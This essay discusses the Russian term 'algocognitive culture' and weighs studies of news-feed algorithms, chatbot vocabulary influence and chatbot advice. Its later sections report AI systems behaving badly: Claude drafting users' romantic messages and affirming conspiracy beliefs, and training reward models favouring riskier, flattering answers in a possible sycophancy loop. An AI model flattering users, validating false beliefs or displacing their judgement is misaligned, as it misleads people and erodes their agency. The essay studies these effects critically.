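# Sergey Karelov's "algocognitive culture" and the co-evolution of human and machine thinking

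## Sergey Karelov and the origin of the term

Algocognitive culture (in Russian, *алгокогнитивная культура*) is a culture in which algorithms that make daily life easier also come to steer what people do, believe and value. The term is used in a Russian-language discussion of how news feeds, recommendation systems and artificial intelligence (AI) affect human thinking. Sergey Karelov, a technology entrepreneur who writes the Telegram channel "Малоизвестное интересное" ("Little-Known Interesting Things"), is one of the writers in that discussion. In 2021, two Moscow scholars took up several of his ideas in the article that brought the term into a Russian academic journal. There is little evidence of who used the term first.

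### What the word means

An algorithm is a procedure that turns an input into an output by definite steps. Here it mostly means the programs that rank posts, recommend purchases and, more recently, answer questions. "Cognitive" refers to noticing, remembering, judging and deciding. People have long used tools to help them think, so much of the term's meaning depends on the word "culture". In *Cognitive Dimension of Security* (2022), Kirill Koktysh and Anna Renard-Koktysh of MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university in Moscow, treat culture as a system of values that orders the outside world for a person. In that sense, a culture becomes algocognitive once algorithms help to set that order as well as carry messages within it.

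In Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh's own definition of the term, networks have spread across the globe, smartphones play a growing part in life, and algorithms make everyday tasks easier. By doing so, the algorithms bring everyday life under "soft control" and then determine more and more of what people do. The control comes through convenience, without anyone forcing the user. For example, a driver who lets a map program choose the route saves effort but no longer makes that choice.

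The abstract of the Russian original, *Когнитивное измерение безопасности* (2021), uses the term more broadly, for the "network reality" that humanity has entered. The English abstract has only "new reality". Researchers can check whether the narrow sense applies by counting the decisions that people leave to a program, but the broad sense covers so much, from shopping to street protest, that it is hard to say what it excludes.

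A social network's news feed is an example of the narrow sense. The program has more posts than anyone could look at, so it scores each one and puts the highest first. It records which posts the reader lingers over, scrolls past or argues under, and scores the next day's posts differently. The reader also learns which subjects everybody seems to be discussing, which tone earns a reply, and what to post to attract attention. The feed therefore partly shapes the reader's later behaviour, which becomes new data for the program.

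Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of Facebook's internal documents, describe a December 2017 change to the company's feed. After the change, a "like" counted for one point, an angry reaction for five, and a repost with a substantial comment for thirty. A post with only 200 likes would score 200, while a post with 20 angry reactions and 10 such reposts would score 400, even though at most thirty people responded to it. A program that ranked posts by this score alone would put the second post first, and some of that post's new readers would get angry too. People who post for a living, including politicians, then have a reason to write more posts like it.

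Cognitive co-evolution is the two-way process in which human thinking and AI systems change each other over time. It is compared to biological co-evolution, in which a flower and the insect that pollinates it adapt to each other over generations. Influence in only one direction would not qualify. A billboard may affect passers-by, but it stays the same, whereas the feed changes with its readers. The program's scores can shift with every click, while a reader's habits and values change more slowly, if at all. Change in the reader is difficult to establish because the feed would look much the same if the program had merely discovered tastes the reader already had. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh find it almost impossible to separate pandering to an audience's tastes from cultivating them.

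The worry about this process concerns human agency, people's capacity to form their own goals and judgements and to act on them. Someone reading a news feed keeps some agency, since they still choose what to read, but they did not choose the points system and probably do not know it. A person can choose freely at each step among options that somebody else has ordered for their own purposes. Agency therefore comes in degrees. Letting a program decide which events are important takes away much more of a reader's judgement than having it sort the news by date, which takes away almost none.

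The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word *inforg*, or informational organism, for a being that lives by exchanging and processing information with others. His term *infosphere* means the whole environment of information, together with the human and artificial agents that act in it. In these terms, the reader and the ranking program act in the same infosphere, and each supplies the other with information.

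### Karelov's public work

Karelov comes to the subject from the technology business. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) lists Karelov in its directory of specialists, *Experts*, as founder and chief technology officer of the company Witology and chairman of the board of the League of Independent Experts. RIAC prepares foreign-policy recommendations for Russian ministries, companies and other organisations. Its Russian publications call the league the League of Independent IT Experts.

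*Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* (Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues, 2018) is a RIAC working paper on the international and social consequences of AI. Its five authors included a legal researcher, a software architect and a specialist in autonomous decision systems. The longest chapter is on "AI nationalism and AI nationalisation". RIAC's English essay *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead* covers the same theme. Its byline lists Karelov's two posts, and the essay gives a good idea of Karelov's interests in 2018.

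Until 2018, Karelov writes there, public debate about AI focused on lost jobs, the legal and ethical problems of devices such as driverless cars, cybersecurity, and a machine revolt at some uncertain date. Then many governments began to publish national AI strategies. Karelov reviewed the roughly twenty published by the end of August and found two trends in all of them. The first, AI nationalism, puts a country's own economic and military interests ahead of international cooperation, open platforms and the free movement of talent. The second, AI nationalisation, pools state and private resources so that companies' work on AI serves the state's strategic aims.

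In this account, part of the pressure comes from what Karelov calls technological entanglement. American companies run AI laboratories in China, Chinese investors own shares in Silicon Valley firms, and thousands of Chinese students attend leading American universities. A government that regards AI as the key to military power therefore finds that it does not fully control the technology, and responds by restricting exports, investment and even open publication.

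Karelov predicts that leading countries will treat the others as AI colonies and enter an arms race with each other. The race could end in a third world war, which Karelov considers more likely, or in a strong AI that removes the competitors "as unnecessary". The essay goes well beyond its evidence here, since national strategies can show what governments intended in 2018 but not which of these outcomes is more probable.

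Karelov gives three reasons why states prize AI: it could raise efficiency across the economy as electricity once did, it could transform weapons and command, and it might let one side overcome nuclear deterrence. He calls all three largely hypothetical extrapolations from the technology of the day, but governments act on them anyway. He argues that at some point the two trends become self-sustaining, and that they would be very hard to stop even if progress in AI were disappointing.

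This resembles the news feed in that what people believe about a technology affects what they build, which affects what they and their rivals believe next. But the actors in the 2018 essay are governments, armies and companies, and Karelov makes no claim in this argument about what AI does to an individual mind.

By 2021 Karelov was also writing about individuals. On 28 June he published an essay on Yandex Zen, a Russian blogging platform, about big changes in "societies, states, and individuals". Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh report his view that the COVID-19 pandemic had pushed the world further online, where social status depends on likes and followers rather than money and power. They also cite an essay on the blogging site Medium about a "triple cultural fracture", Karelov's name for the joint rise of a culture of surveillance, a post-truth culture and a cancel culture.

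Karelov also used his Telegram channel to tell Russian readers about a trial of PEACH, a coaching app meant to help people change their own personality traits, which Swiss and American universities had tested. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh cite both his report and the researchers' own publication. They then draw their own conclusions about the mass reprogramming of societies, but a coaching trial with volunteers is very different from control over an unwilling public.

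### The history of the term

The best-documented date for the term is 22 October 2021, when the Moscow journal *Международные процессы* (*International Trends*) received the manuscript of *Когнитивное измерение безопасности*. The journal accepted it on 26 December and published it in the last issue of the year, with "algocognitive culture" as the first keyword. The English translation followed in 2022. The article is mainly about state security, especially the chance that outsiders could steer a society through its networks.

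Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh do not mention Karelov when they introduce the word. They write that it is already common in English, though unfamiliar to Russians, and refer to a 2019 book by James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis of the Earth as a self-regulating system. This is weak support, because one book could show that Lovelock used the word, but hardly that English speakers commonly do. The reference includes no page number or quotation, and both language versions misspell the name as "Lavelock". Later in the article, they return to Lovelock for another word, *novacene*, his name for a coming age in which the mastery of information is the driving force. They may have taken the general picture from Lovelock and the label from somewhere else.

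Circumstantial evidence makes Karelov a possible source of the word. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh were reading Karelov as they worked. According to their notes, they consulted the Zen essay on 4 October 2021, the Telegram channel on 7 October and the Medium essay on 7 November, two weeks after the journal received the manuscript. But they name Karelov when they borrow the triple fracture and the remark about likes, so it would be odd for them to take their first keyword from Karelov without credit. Authors do sometimes pick up a word without remembering where. Even if Karelov used the word earlier, that would not prove that Karelov coined it, because Karelov also uses other people's terms. In the 2018 essay, for example, Karelov credits the spread of "AI nationalism" to an essay of that title by the British investor Ian Hogarth.

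Russian scholars also use a related term, "algorithmic culture". Regina Penner (2026) starts from it in *Из алгоритмической культуры в алгоритмическую рациональность* and describes algorithms as active agents in social, cultural and cognitive processes, which is close to what Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh mean. "Algorithmic culture" could describe a society that merely uses many algorithms, but "algocognitive" refers to thinking, so anyone who uses it needs some evidence that people's thinking has changed.

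## Three readings: state security, a new rationality, human adaptation

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh treat algocognitive culture as a danger to the state. Regina Penner, a philosopher at South Ural State University, is more interested in how reasoning changes when people model it on computation. Anders Högberg, an archaeologist at Linnaeus University in Sweden, sees people adapting to a new tool, as their ancestors did for millions of years.

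### A threat to state security

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh start with socialisation, the process by which people learn the norms and values of their society. They argue that people check their ideas and goals against those of others, many of whom are now on social networks. Status offline takes effort, knowledge and skill, while online it takes only the ability to create hype regularly. A large following then brings money and influence. They conclude that social networks form a rival system of socialisation, more powerful than the traditional one, and that companies rather than states control it.

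Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh next claim that networks separate emotion from purposeful action. A student who wants the satisfaction of passing an exam normally has to study for it. On a network, satisfaction comes sooner and more reliably, because designers can arrange for almost every attempt to end in some reward. They compare this to a drug, which gives pleasure without the activity normally needed to get it. The feelings are real but no longer serve the person's own goals, so somebody else can supply the goal. They draw on the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who held that people must let an intense experience cool before they can learn from it. A constant feed leaves no time for that. They stretch the idea much further when they explain school shootings as revenge on a real world where status won online doesn't count, and they offer no evidence about any particular attacker.

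They call the resulting weakness cognitive vulnerability, meaning that large numbers of people can adopt outside ideas and values through networks without examining them critically. They expect the first to succumb to be frustrated and deprived people, who are also the easiest for organisers to mobilise.

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh illustrate where this leads with the sophists, the paid teachers of argument in ancient Athens. Protagoras taught that man is the measure of all things, and Gorgias undertook to praise or condemn anything regardless of its actual properties. In their account, a rising merchant class wanted reasons to put its own interests above the values of an older farming society, and the sophists supplied them. They see American information corporations in the merchants' role today. They also see the post-truth culture of Karelov's "triple cultural fracture" in the sophists'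 relativism, and its cancel culture in ostracism, the Athenian practice of banishing prominent citizens. They write that Socrates, Plato and Aristotle eventually defeated the sophists by restoring general standards of judgement.

This analogy leads into their remedy, a shared standard that stands above the individual. But it also weakens their case against algorithms. Athens had relativism, paid persuasion and public banishment without computers, so the same things today could have causes other than news feeds.

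### Belarus in 2020

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh's main case is the protest movement in Belarus. On 9 August 2020 the election commission announced that Alyaksandr Lukashenka, president for 26 years, had won more than 80% of the vote, and mass protests followed. In their account, the protests were kept going by a small nucleus, which was controlled mainly by one channel on the messaging service Telegram. The crowd followed step-by-step commands sent to their phones. The organisers also structured the protests as a game or quest, which made them grow rapidly at first but lose their purpose within weeks.

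There is some evidence of central coordination. The largest channels belonged to Nexta, a project run from abroad that had more than two million subscribers at its peak. In an interview cited in iSANS's *Telegram in Belarus*, Nexta's founder said that the administrators of the largest channels drew up protest plans in a private chat.

But hundreds of anonymous users also sent Nexta reports, photos and videos, so many that the founder hired three people to sort them, according to Global Voices' *How one Telegram channel became central to Belarus protests* (2020). Activists started some other channels only after the police violence, according to DFRLab's *Activists use Telegram to coordinate Belarus protests* (2020). Protesters also didn't depend on one service. About 80% of those surveyed for Good Authority's *There’s more to Belarus’s Telegram revolution than a cellphone app* also used Facebook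 every day, and 70% used the chat app Viber. Alla Hurska reports that Roman Protasevich, one of Nexta's leaders, said advertising paid for the channel, although it also collected $47,000 in donations in August. That is Nexta's own account, and it doesn't rule out other backers.

The order of events fits domestic grievances better. Onuch, Sasse and Michiels (2023), in *Flowers, Tractors, & Telegram*, write that activists inside Belarus planned the first actions in advance, and that ten localities saw protests on election day. Over the next few days the security forces arrested more than 7,000 people and disrupted the internet across the country. News of torture spread through families, friends and neighbours, and on 16 August an estimated 100,000 to 200,000 people marched in Minsk. If commands sent to phones had driven the protests, cutting the connection should have shrunk them. Koktysh and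 Renard-Koktysh write that slowing and blocking mobile internet that autumn hampered coordination but failed to stop the protests. They take this as a sign of how strong the outside influence was, but it is at least as good a sign that people had their own reasons to protest.

Protesters also gave those reasons in surveys. *Belarus at a crossroads* (Douglas, Elsner and colleagues, 2021) reports a December 2020 survey of just over 2,000 people aged 16 to 64 in towns and cities of more than 20,000 inhabitants. About 65% agreed at least partly that the authorities had falsified the result, and 14% had joined protests since the election. Protesters most often said they joined because they were shocked by the violence against other protesters. Only around a tenth of them first joined in September or later, so few needed weeks of persuasion. *Belarus rises* (Onuch, 2020) reports another survey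 in which 98% of protesters cited the mass arrests and brutality, and nearly as many cited the falsified election. Chatham House's *What Belarusians Think About Their Country's Crisis* (2020) found that even in a group that tended to support Lukashenka, only 60% thought the election was fair.

The surveys cannot rule out the outside-control theory, because manipulated people can also sincerely report reasons of their own. Douglas and colleagues ran theirs online, and over 70% of their respondents got their news mainly from social and online media, so many had presumably seen the violence on a screen. But the arrests and beatings were real, and a channel that shows them is informing people, even if its owner hopes that they will march. Domestic grievances therefore better explain why people protested, and Telegram helps explain how so many of them met at the same place and time. Kananovich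 (2023) takes a similar middle position, treating digital tools as one of several ways protesters coordinated.

The case has another weakness as evidence about algocognitive culture, because a Telegram channel shows posts in the order its owner published them and no program ranks them by likely reaction. In this respect Nexta was more like a radio station that takes many listener calls than like Facebook's feed. The protests can show that networks matter in politics, but they are not evidence about ranking algorithms.

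### China's answer

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh consider China the first state to respond with a clear policy. They write in their abstract that it "nationalized algorithms on September 1, 2021" and gave the Communist Party control over them. Their chronology lists no such event on that day. It begins on 27 August, when the Chinese internet regulator issued provisions on recommendation algorithms, and continues with new restrictions on television shows on 2 September and a pledge of self-discipline by the big platforms on 11 September. The 27 August text was a draft for public comment, and the final provisions took effect on 1 March 2022.

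"Nationalised" is also the wrong word for what China did, which was to regulate the algorithms, including the values they should promote. The provisions, as Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh quote them, require companies to obey the law, respect fairness and transparency, protect minors and "uphold mainstream value orientations", and a regulator checks that they comply. Nothing there transfers a program or a company to the state. The two scholars themselves write later in the article that the aim was an ethical framework for limiting what companies do.

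That reach attracts Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh. They think that China is replacing individual freedom with social justice as its leading idea, and that people with a strong social identity are harder to "reprogram". They doubt that other countries can easily copy the policy, since Europe has no social networks of its own and a liberal state has little basis for imposing such rules. A more basic problem is that their definition of cognitive vulnerability covers only influence from outside. It does not apply when a government uses the feed to instil values that its own citizens never examine, although those citizens have no more say than before.

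### Penner's algorithmic rationality

Penner describes a change that could happen under any government. In an algorithmic culture, people live among programs that suggest films, news and partners. Algorithmic rationality begins when people take the way these programs work as a standard for their own thought. Penner defines it as a way of making decisions using data and a sequence of operations. It involves calculating probabilities, predicting behaviour and picking the best available option, often before the person notices there is a choice.

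Penner contrasts algorithmic rationality, which rests on optimising a computation and leaves less room for chance, with scientific rationality, which rests on critical reflection about reality. Penner also draws on the philosopher Vladimir Shalak's distinction between scientific laws, which describe how phenomena are connected, and algorithms, which prescribe actions that lead to a set goal. A law of cooling, for example, describes how fast a room loses heat, and a scientist has to question it if the measurements disagree. A thermostat's program switches the heating on when the temperature falls below a target of, say, 21 degrees. An engineer can keep making the program more efficient without asking whether 21 degrees is a sensible target.

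The same is true of a feed optimized for time spent on the site. Penner lists three limits of this kind of reasoning: its results are only as good as its data, it cannot account for why one option might be morally or culturally better, and even its makers often cannot explain a particular result.

People learn the habit partly through play. Penner draws on Alexander Galloway, the media theorist who introduced the term "algorithmic culture" in a 2006 book on video games. To win at *Civilization*, a strategy game about building an empire, a player has to work out what the program rewards and act accordingly. Penner sees people adjusting their behaviour in the same way to the rating systems of services such as Uber and Tinder.

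Adjusting to a rating is different from reasoning like an algorithm, however. A driver may be polite for the sake of five stars and still think the system foolish. Penner's best example also shows changed behaviour without showing that people reason like algorithms. The anthropologist Fabian Broeker spent a year observing people in Berlin who used dating apps, and found that moving a conversation from the app to WhatsApp meant letting the other person into one's private life. Penner takes the study as evidence that the apps determine how romance unfolds, but the users themselves gave that move its meaning. The contrast with science is also less sharp in practice, since scientists optimise calculations too, and a company can test its program's predictions against what users do. Penner's distinction is most useful for asking who chose the target of any such system and whether anyone can challenge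 it.

### Högberg's adaptable brain

In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, Anders Högberg (2026) calls the idea of a "Stone Age brain" a myth. Many popular books use this idea to explain the strains of digital life: the brain evolved for small groups of hunter-gatherers and has hardly changed since, so it fits badly with phones and feeds. Högberg argues that tools and minds have shaped each other since the oldest known stone tools were made, about 3.3 million years ago. Humans cannot survive without technology, so they have no natural, tool-free way of thinking to return to.

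Högberg's simplest example is a blind person's stick. With practice, the person stops noticing the stick in their hand and feels the ground at its tip, so the tool becomes part of how they perceive. Högberg expects something similar with AI and points to devices that help people who have lost their speech regain some of it. He calls the process cognitive co-evolution and considers its outcome unpredictable.

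Högberg's argument conflates changes on very different timescales. His evidence for the evolution of the brain comes from the archaeologist Marlize Lombard, who links bowhunting to demands on attention. Lombard concludes that the relevant capacities may have developed strongly from around 160,000 years ago and reached the modern range by about 100,000 years ago. This shows that the *Homo sapiens* brain evolved, but 100,000 years ago was still the Stone Age, so someone who believes that people today have a Stone Age brain could accept all of this evidence.

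Plasticity, the brain's capacity to change with experience during a single life, is the better support for Högberg. People learn to read, drive and type although humans did not evolve to do any of these. Högberg also cites epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA itself, but he writes only that these may pass to later generations. Plasticity is enough to refute the idea that the brain is fixed for one way of life. It does not show whether a particular change is good for the person, because a brain can adapt to a bad habit as readily as to a useful skill.

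Högberg presents the article as theory, without new findings, and does not judge the development to be good or bad. He also includes a list of open questions, edited from a brainstorming session with the AI model Claude, as an example of human and machine thinking together. The questions include how people can notice that they have handed over a mental task they should have kept, and whether they are gaining new strengths or only new dependencies.

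### Where the authors disagree

Karelov's word "fracture" implies a break with the past. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh also write of a new reality, although their comparison with Athens makes much of it look old. For Penner, the novelty is the step from living among algorithms to thinking by their standards. Högberg stresses continuity with earlier tools, but people can use a very old capacity to adapt to something new. Even he compares AI to the last time *Homo sapiens* met an unfamiliar intelligence, when they interbred with Neanderthals and Denisovans some 45,000 to 65,000 years ago.

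These writers also disagree about who is acting. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh hold the owners responsible, since companies create algorithms to serve their commercial aims. In Karelov's 2018 essay on AI nationalism, the actors were mostly governments and companies. Penner describes algorithms as agents of a sort, but also accepts Shalak's point that some agent stands behind every algorithm. For Högberg, thinking arises from brain, body, tool and surroundings together, so it is hard to single out one actor. When Facebook changed the points in its feed, people at the company made the decision and could have decided otherwise. This supports holding the owners responsible, even where nobody at the company can predict which posts will spread.

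Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh are the most pessimistic about human adaptation. They write of a mass decline in "human quality", by which they mean weaker cognitive abilities and blurred ethical standards. Penner sees a threat to critical thinking and creative intuition, but also a new world opening up. Högberg leaves open whether adaptation is a loss. Karelov's 2021 essay, published on Yandex Zen, has a subtitle about why people must be ready for more changes, which suggests he is more interested in preparing for them than in mourning what is lost. Whether adaptation is a loss depends on which abilities people lose and gain, which none of these writers measured.

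Their remedies follow from these differences. Högberg wants people to practise imagining several possible futures so that they notice changes in their own thinking early. Penner calls for individuals and society to reflect, and for public mechanisms that bring criticism and ethical judgement back into digital life. None of them expects companies to reform on their own, and the Chinese platforms made their pledge only after the state had acted. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh want the state to set the values, which is where they differ most from Karelov's 2018 view that it was dangerous for states to take control of AI for their own ends.

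## What the evidence shows about algorithms, thinking and agency

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering or judging, to an outside tool. A driver who lets a map program choose the route is offloading for that journey. A driver who can no longer find the way without the program has lost a skill. If drivers in general stop expecting one another to know the way, the culture has changed. Researchers can observe offloading while people use the tool, but they have to take the tool away and test people again to find a lasting loss of skill. To find a cultural change, they have to follow many people over years, including some who seldom use the tool.

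### The PEACH trial

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh make their most dramatic claim about PEACH, the coaching app that Karelov described on Telegram. They write that its users' personality traits changed "beyond recognition" in three months, and that relatives, friends and partners confirmed this. The wording is theirs, and their note cites Karelov's channel without naming a post, so it does not establish that Karelov put the result so strongly.

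Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, reported a much smaller change. They recruited 1,523 people, gave some of them the app at once and made a control group wait a month for it. They measured change in *d*, the average shift divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. People who wanted more of a trait reported a gain of 0.52, and people who wanted less of one reported a fall of 0.58. On a bell-shaped scale, a gain of 0.52 would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile, which friends might notice but which would not make the person unrecognisable.

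Friends, relatives and partners noticed less change. They saw a gain of 0.35 in people who wanted to increase a trait, and a fall of 0.22, too small to rule out chance, in people who wanted to decrease one. The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended. But the control group waited only one month, so for most of the three-month course there was no untreated group to compare with.

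Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* and found that only 36.2% of the 1,523 participants had completed the final questionnaire. If people who felt no benefit were more likely to drop out, the results overstate the app's effect. The changes also varied within each trait. People who wanted to become more extraverted reported a large rise in sociability (0.89) but no clear change in assertiveness or energy. Those who wanted to become more conscientious felt more productive and better organised, but no more responsible.

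The original trial had no placebo, so some of the change could come from taking part in any structured programme. *Can personality be deliberately changed?* describes a trial of a different eight-week online training with 3,434 adults, some of whom did a placebo activity. The placebo group became more extraverted and agreeable and less neurotic, to about the same degree as the training group. People who knew the participants saw no difference between the groups in the character strengths that participants had set out to build. These results are a good reason to be careful with self-reports, though they don't show that PEACH failed.

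PEACH users also chose which trait to change and in which direction, although they could not choose to increase negative emotions. They used the app to pursue their own goals, which is closer to a gain in agency than a loss. The trial is therefore not evidence of the mass reprogramming that Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh fear.

### News feeds and political feeling

Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh also cite research as convincing proof that social networks deepen political division. They say users repost direct attacks on opponents far more often than simple expressions of emotion. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words in each post that named the other political side, including politicians'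 names and labels such as "leftist". Each such word was associated with a 67% increase in the odds that a post was shared, compared with 14% for a word of negative emotion and 10% for one of moral outrage or similar feeling.

However, a mention of the other side is not necessarily an attack. One of the most popular posts from the liberal outlets simply announced Donald Trump's impeachment, and it counted because it named him. Hostility was clearly part of the pattern, since each mention of opponents went with about twice as many "angry" reactions. But the findings are correlational, and Rathje and colleagues could not determine how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. They also did not measure readers' opinions, so their results cannot show that anyone became more polarised.

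Later researchers ran experiments to better identify causes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of an election year. Participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded. An AI model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts that had at least four. After three days of unchanged feeds, the extension moved flagged posts down for one group and added more for another. Each group had its own control group with an ordinary feed.

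A week later, people who had seen fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees cooler than theirs. The true effects could be close to zero or almost twice as large. Piccardi and colleagues compare the estimated effects to about three years of the long-term growth in partisan hostility among Americans. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which matters for agency because people cannot easily resist an influence they don't notice. The new order had no significant effect on how much people used X, liked posts or reposted them, so a company might be able to show less hostility without losing much business.

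The extension shows what effects a feed can have, but it doesn't measure the effects of X's own algorithm. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is like moving from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The switch had no significant effect on party loyalty or on hostility between parties.

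Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to a chronological feed. This may also help explain why an earlier experiment that replaced the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on political attitudes. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people, who had all chosen to avoid X's default feed and so may differ from ordinary users.

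These experiments can distinguish pandering to people's tastes from cultivating them, which Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh thought almost impossible. Random assignment makes the groups' tastes similar at the start, so later differences between them come from the feed. The differences found so far are small, but they appeared within weeks. Experiments this short can't show whether the differences would accumulate over years or level off.

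### Chatbots and everyday speech

Vocabulary is one of the few parts of culture that researchers can count on a large scale. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared more than 30,000 papers and 1,000 talks from machine-learning conferences. Words that chatbots use often, such as "significant", had become more common in both abstracts and talks. But academics often speak from notes, which a chatbot may have edited.

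Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied podcasts and later extended their data to April 2026. They used software to identify 824,634 episodes of unscripted conversation. To find which words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they had it edit human-written texts and compared the edited versions with the originals. "Delve" ranked at or near the top.

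They then estimated how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. They based the estimate on words that ChatGPT does not favour, combined to match the use of "delve" as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes with "delve" was about 44% above the estimate. The share was 31% above it for business podcasts and slightly below it for sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a margin that is hard to attribute to chance.

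Use of "delve" then fell. By the last six months of the data, it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample from all categories. The decline began around mid-2024, when people were starting to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI was releasing a new model to free users. Later models used the word much less. Other words common in AI writing, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their old levels.

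Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such a change by having 496 native English speakers play a picture-guessing game with one. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After 12 rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its preferred word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

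This is good evidence that chatbots affect how people talk, at least among English-speaking podcasters, but much weaker evidence that they affect how people think. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, and adopting a word such as "mug" doesn't show that someone has changed their mind. The experiment also lasted only one session. Testing Penner's idea that people come to reason by the standards of algorithms would require comparing how people weigh reasons or choose goals before and after long use.

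### Judgement in real conversations

Chatbots also give advice, including on matters where a person's own values should decide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the paper's four authors, were then at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. A Claude model rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

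Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risk occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

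In some of these conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner. Claude wrote the exact messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. In others, Claude assured users that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

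The ratings are approximate. The model came within one level of human raters in more than 95% of cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. There was also no comparison with people who took the same problem to a friend, a website or nobody. That comparison matters because bad advice from a chatbot weakens someone's judgement only if they would otherwise have judged better.

Handing over a decision can also help. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review experiments in which people let a program act for them. In bargaining games, people behaved more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. In a game where groups had to reach a shared target or risk a loss, groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed an agent to play for them. One explanation is that using an agent helped people stick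 to their plan when they might have reacted emotionally to other players. Most participants still said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. In other experiments, however, people became more likely to cheat when a machine could do it for them.

None of this measures lasting loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues studied what users did in conversations, not what they could still do alone. They also don't count every lost skill as a loss of power. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where they want to go with satellite navigation. Losing the ability to see one's situation accurately, work out what one values or act on it is different. A user who asks a chatbot to script fifty messages in a row may have lost the ability to write them, may never have had it or may still have it. To find out, researchers would have to ask such users to write unaided every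 few months and compare them with similar people who had not relied on a chatbot. These tests would also show whether the adaptation Högberg describes gives people new strengths.

### Influence in both directions

Cognitive co-evolution also requires people to change the machines. Han and colleagues set out a research agenda for societies in which humans and AI systems influence each other. To study how machines affect people, they propose experiments that give groups different ranking systems, such as one that aims for engagement and another that aims for variety. To study how people affect machines, they propose examining how human ratings shape AI models in training. Companies keep the behaviour that users like.

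They also suggest mathematical models and simulated societies of chatbots, which can run through many generations quickly. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so researchers would have to check those assumptions against experiments with real people. Han and colleagues regard the link between short experiments and long-term change as an open problem.

The X experiment comes fairly close to a two-way process. The algorithm affected whom people followed, and their new choices then affected what they saw, even in a chronological feed. The history of "delve" may be another example. People picked up the word and then began to avoid it, and OpenAI's models changed too. But Yakura and colleagues have strong evidence only that people picked up the word. Public embarrassment about using it began at about the same time as the new models came out, so it is hard to tell which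 caused the decline.

Companies use human ratings to train chatbots, so the most worrying possibility is that a model could learn to flatter people, who could come to rely on the flattery and reward it again. Users who sent feedback to Anthropic gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk to their judgement. Sharma and colleagues also found that a program that scores answers for use in training sometimes gave the riskier answer a higher score. Moderate and severe risks became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. A loop of flattery and reward would produce such a rise, but a change in who sends feedback could also explain it.

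To test the whole loop, researchers could train one copy of a model on users' immediate ratings and another on the same users' ratings a month later, once they knew how the advice had turned out. They would then randomly assign new users to one of the two copies, test their judgement without the chatbot, and repeat the process with the new users' ratings. If immediate approval increases dependence, the difference in judgement between the two groups should grow with each round.
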